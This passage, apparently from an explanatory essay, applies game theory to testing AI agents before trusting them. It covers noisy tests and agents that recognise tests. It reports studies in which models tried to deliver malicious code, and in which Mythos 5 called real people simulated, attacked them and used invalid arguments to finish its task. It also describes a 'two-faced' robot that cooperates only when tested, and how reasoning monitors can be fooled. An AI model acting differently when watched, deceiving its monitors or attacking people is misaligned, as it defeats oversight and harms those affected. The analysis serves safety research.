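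In the original trust game, by contrast, a few samples can work better than exact probabilities. Mixed-strategy simulation failed there because Alice would accept a 99 per cent robot once she had seen its probabilities, so Bob had no reason to send an honest one. Suppose instead that she runs the robot n times, for $2,000 in all, and Trusts it only if it Cooperates every time. As under pure-strategy simulation, she tests 80 per cent of the time and otherwise Trusts blindly. A robot that Cooperates with probability p then earns Bob

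(100 − 80p) · (0.8pⁿ + 0.2)

The first factor is Bob's average payoff when she Trusts, and the second is the probability that she does. A fully honest robot and one that always Defects both earn him 20, whatever n is. With one run, he does better with a robot that tosses a coin, which earns him 36. With four runs, a robot that cooperates 95 per cent of the time earns him slightly more than 20. With five runs, no robot earns him more than 20, because every small cut in the cooperation rate loses him more through failed tests than it gains him through theft. Bob then sends an honest robot 98 per cent of the time and a pure defector 2 per cent of the time, and the payoffs are again 17.6 and 20.

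Alice's strict rule is believable here because she knows so little. If the robot Defects in one run out of five, she would naturally estimate that it Cooperates 80 per cent of the time. That is below the 83.3 per cent she needs, so she really would Walk Out. If it Defected once in a hundred runs, she would estimate 99 per cent and Trust it, and Bob could go back to cutting its cooperation rate. The number of runs therefore has to be fixed in advance. If Alice could easily order another hundred after an odd result, she would, and Bob would know that.

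### When the signal is noisy or missing

In Solan and Yariv's *Games with espionage* (2004), two players settle on their strategies before play begins, and one of them can buy noisy information about what the other has decided. The signal depends on the action the opponent has actually chosen, so this is pure-strategy simulation with errors. Solan and Yariv characterise all the payoff distributions that such spying can produce in equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper covers games with several moves, where the spy learns something about how the opponent plans to respond later. That is closer to the case of a robot, whose whole plan of action Alice might want to know.

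Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, consider a signal that is never wrong but sometimes fails to arrive. A player pays an oracle any amount x, and the oracle reveals the opponent's action with probability I(x). If the oracle reveals nothing, the player must choose without that information. They find that the equilibrium changes abruptly at critical values of I(x).

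The trust game has such a critical value. Suppose Alice pays $2,000 for an answer that arrives with a fixed probability. Solving the game as before gives:

| Chance of an answer | How often the robot Defects | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 17.3 | 20 |
| 70% | 16.7% | 9.7 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| below 12% | (no simulation equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |

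If more than 80 per cent of Alice's tests give a result, she can deter theft while still Trusting whenever she has no answer. Below that level, she has to pay for a test every time and Walk Out on some of the robots she gets no answer about, and Bob Defects much more often. Both still profit even if half of her tests fail to give a result. Wrong answers do far more damage, since the simulation equilibrium disappears once more than one in six is wrong. Alice should therefore generally prefer a testing firm that admits when it couldn't reach a conclusion.

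Better information can also hurt the player who gets it, as in the commitment game. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* analyses a monopolist who may expand capacity to keep a rival out, and a rival who spies on that decision. If both know how precise the spying is, the monopolist benefits from it, and benefits more as it becomes more precise, while very precise spying leaves the spy worse off. If only the spy knows the precision, precise spying benefits the spy. Alice might therefore do better to hide how good her tools are in games where Bob wants to be observed. In the trust game she should advertise them, because her tests protect her mainly by discouraging Bob from sending dishonest robots.

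### Agents that recognise a test

All these errors affect honest and dishonest robots alike. A robot that recognises tests is more dangerous, because Bob can exploit the error. Suppose he builds a two-faced robot that Cooperates when it knows it is being tested and Defects otherwise. If it recognises every test, it always passes and then steals $100,000. It earns Bob more than an honest robot whether or not Alice simulates, so he always sends it. Alice then learns nothing from the test, and she Walks Out.

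Suppose the robot recognises a test only with probability r, and never mistakes a real deal for a test. When Alice simulates with probability s, the two-faced robot earns Bob 100(1 − s) + 100rs. He is indifferent between this and the honest robot's 20 when s = 0.8/(1 − r). She is willing to randomise when he sends the two-faced robot with probability 0.02/(1 − r). At r = 10 per cent, she simulates 89 per cent of the time and still averages 17.3. At 20 per cent, she has to simulate every time and averages 17. Above 20 per cent, the equilibrium disappears and both get nothing, because theft is more profitable than honesty even if Alice always simulates. She would have little warning, since her payoff hardly falls until r passes that threshold.

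Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often current models notice that something is artificial. They put eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' private reasoning, to see how often a model stated that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
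|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A model can also notice that it is being tested on its conduct, whether or not it thinks the setting is artificial. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment (whether a model acts as intended) 45 per cent of the time. Anthropic's later models suspected such a test much more often, and they were also the ones that hardly ever attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether those models behave better or have become better at spotting tests.

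None of these figures is r, because the two-faced robot has to both recognise the test and act on it, and a model may notice a test without writing it down. But if a robot recognised tests as often as Mythos 5 did when asked, and used the knowledge against Alice, its r would be far above the 20 per cent limit. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra's results out of their replay of the incident because the model suspected a simulation too often for them to be confident in the conclusions.

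Repeating the test helps only if the robot recognises some runs as tests and misses others. If it had an independent 45 per cent chance of recognising each run, it would recognise three in a row only 9 per cent of the time, and Alice could rely on three runs. More likely, all three would contain the same giveaway, such as a bank that responds too quickly.

A robot that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Some of the models that attacked said that their targets were part of the exercise, and a model that correctly believes this might behave better with real people. The July incident is a reason not to rely much on this possibility, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation. Alice should therefore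 give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

Reading the robot's reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model. One was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which is just as likely if the maintainer is a real person who uses such assistants. All the invalid arguments were for the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. A monitor that looks for signs of bad intent in a robot's reasoning could easily accept an argument like that.

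### Agents that can't tell whether they are simulated

It is enough that the agent can't tell whether it is in the test or the real game; it doesn't have to believe the test is real. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why this uncertainty matters. In its first example, two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma watch a single simulation of themselves playing, then play for real. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, because an agent that has just watched the simulation knows it is in the real game, where its action can no longer influence what its partner does.

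The second device lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time, there is a 1 per cent chance that the device does not run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends, after 99 simulations on average. An agent that has watched 30 simulations might itself be inside a 31st, and the chance that it is real is 1 per cent.

Suppose both agents cooperate as long as every simulation they have watched shows cooperation, and defect otherwise. As in the earlier example, mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1 and a successful betrayal 4. An agent that defects gains 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents watching it will defect as well, and its real counterpart gets 1 instead of 3. Defecting changes its payoff by an average of 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperation holds as long as the device refuses at most two-thirds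 of the time.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly with no fixed end. The known results about which outcomes repetition can sustain therefore apply here too, and some of those outcomes are unfair. For example, one agent could demand to be allowed to cheat whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. They also prove that a device that can run only a limited number of simulations is equivalent to a game with a fixed number of rounds. This limit destroys cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that has watched the maximum number of simulations knows it is real and defects, so the agents one level below gain nothing by cooperating and defect too, and so on down the chain.

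Unlike in Alice's case, both agents take part in every simulation and watch it together, and neither pays for it. But the reason to cooperate is similar. If Bob's robot can't tell whether it is in a test, it has to assume that its choice may decide whether Alice Trusts.

The argument also assumes that simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world. An agent that cared about its score inside the simulation would defect there. Mythos 5 departed from the assumption in another way, by treating the idea that its targets were simulated as permission to attack them. An agent that fit the theory would behave as well as it could if it thought it was probably in a simulation, because its conduct there would determine how others treated it in reality.

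### Whether the tested robot is the one Alice meets

In 2023 Kovařík and colleagues acknowledged that Bob might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. For Alice, a swapped robot is equivalent to one that recognises the test. If Bob can substitute an honest robot for a dishonest one during the test with probability r, the calculations above still apply, and cooperation collapses when r exceeds one in five.

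Bob may also change the robot without meaning to deceive anyone. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. A test of either version would have been a very poor guide to the other. In the AISI experiments, the researchers also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to see everything the models might do. That suited their purpose, but Alice needs to know how the robot behaves with the filters, tools and instructions it will have in the actual game.

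A robot's memory also affects its behaviour. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with copies that started each game afresh. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 checked its teammates' work 2.8 times per game without memory, but 0.4 times once it remembered a run of games with a reliable teammate. If Alice tests a fresh copy of a robot that has been dealing with clients for months, the original may behave quite differently from the copy.

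### A strategic Bob or a fixed population

The equilibria in the trust game also assume that Bob chooses his robot with Alice's test in mind. Kovařík and colleagues contrast this with unpublished work by Eric Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, who study the simulation of AI agents drawn from a fixed population. They distinguish screening, which filters out bad agents that already exist, from disciplining, which makes agents behave better because they might be simulated.

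If a fixed 5 per cent of robots Defect, Alice should simulate every robot when simulation costs $2,000, which gives her 17 on average instead of the 14 she would get by trusting them all. At $10,000 she should simulate none. Cheaper simulation therefore leads to more simulation here, whereas with a strategic Bob it leads to fewer dishonest robots and leaves her simulation rate unchanged. She also doesn't need to be unpredictable, since nothing she does affects the 5 per cent.

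A general-purpose model with millions of users is much the same whoever tests it, so a single customer's tests mostly just screen it. Over time, though, its maker retrains it and can discard versions that fail tests. Successive versions then adapt to the tests, much as Bob would, either by becoming more honest or by getting better at recognising tests. The AISI results on Anthropic's newer models fit either explanation.

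### Whether AI agents pay to check

In the theory, Alice works out exactly how often to simulate. If she leaves the decision to her own AI agent, its habits matter as well. Chen tested such habits with a survival game in which four agents have to find a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to its own arithmetic puzzle and can see only who has endorsed the answers to the others. In each round, an agent can do nothing, pay a coin to check a teammate's answer by seeing and solving the puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents start with four coins and keep any they have left if they escape.

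The same language model played three of the agents, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable on a fixed schedule. Chen used six models, all since superseded, and measured trust as the drop in checking compared with a copy of the same model that had no memory of earlier games:

| Checks per game | No memory | Reliable teammate | After one early mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
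| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models learned to check a reliable teammate much less, while the two smaller ones changed little. GPT-5.1 finished with the most coins in every version of the game and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the fewest. When the teammate sometimes failed, 99 per cent of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered, so it was paying for information it didn't use. Each model with memory had only five to ten runs per schedule of mistakes, so the differences between individual models are less certain than the overall pattern.

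The game differs from the trust game in important ways. Doing nothing is dangerous, whereas Alice can Walk Out without losing anything. The scripted teammate also gains nothing by being wrong and doesn't respond to how often the others check. Players can therefore sensibly stop checking it after a run of good results, because the value of the information really has fallen.

Against a strategic Bob, the same habit would expose Alice to theft. She has to keep simulating 80 per cent of the time, however honest his robots have been, so that theft is no more profitable than honesty. If she lowered her rate to 20 per cent after a clean record, a defecting robot would earn Bob 80 on average and an honest one 20. He would then build up a good record and steal, unless he valued future deals with her enough to hold back.

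Bob could also time his thefts. After two mistakes in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 per cent of its later checks at the culprit. When the two mistakes were further apart, the figure was only 24 per cent, about what it would be if Sonnet spread its checks evenly over the four puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern less strongly, with 53 and 37 per cent. If Bob knew this, he would leave a few honest deals between thefts.

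In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, models were given the full code of short programs and predicted what the programs would do. Unlike Alice, the models paid nothing to look and lost nothing if they were wrong. A closer test of the theory would let one model choose or write a program for a single deal and let another decide whether to pay to run it. The experimenters could then raise the price and test the theory's prediction that the first model would become more dishonest while the second kept checking just as often.
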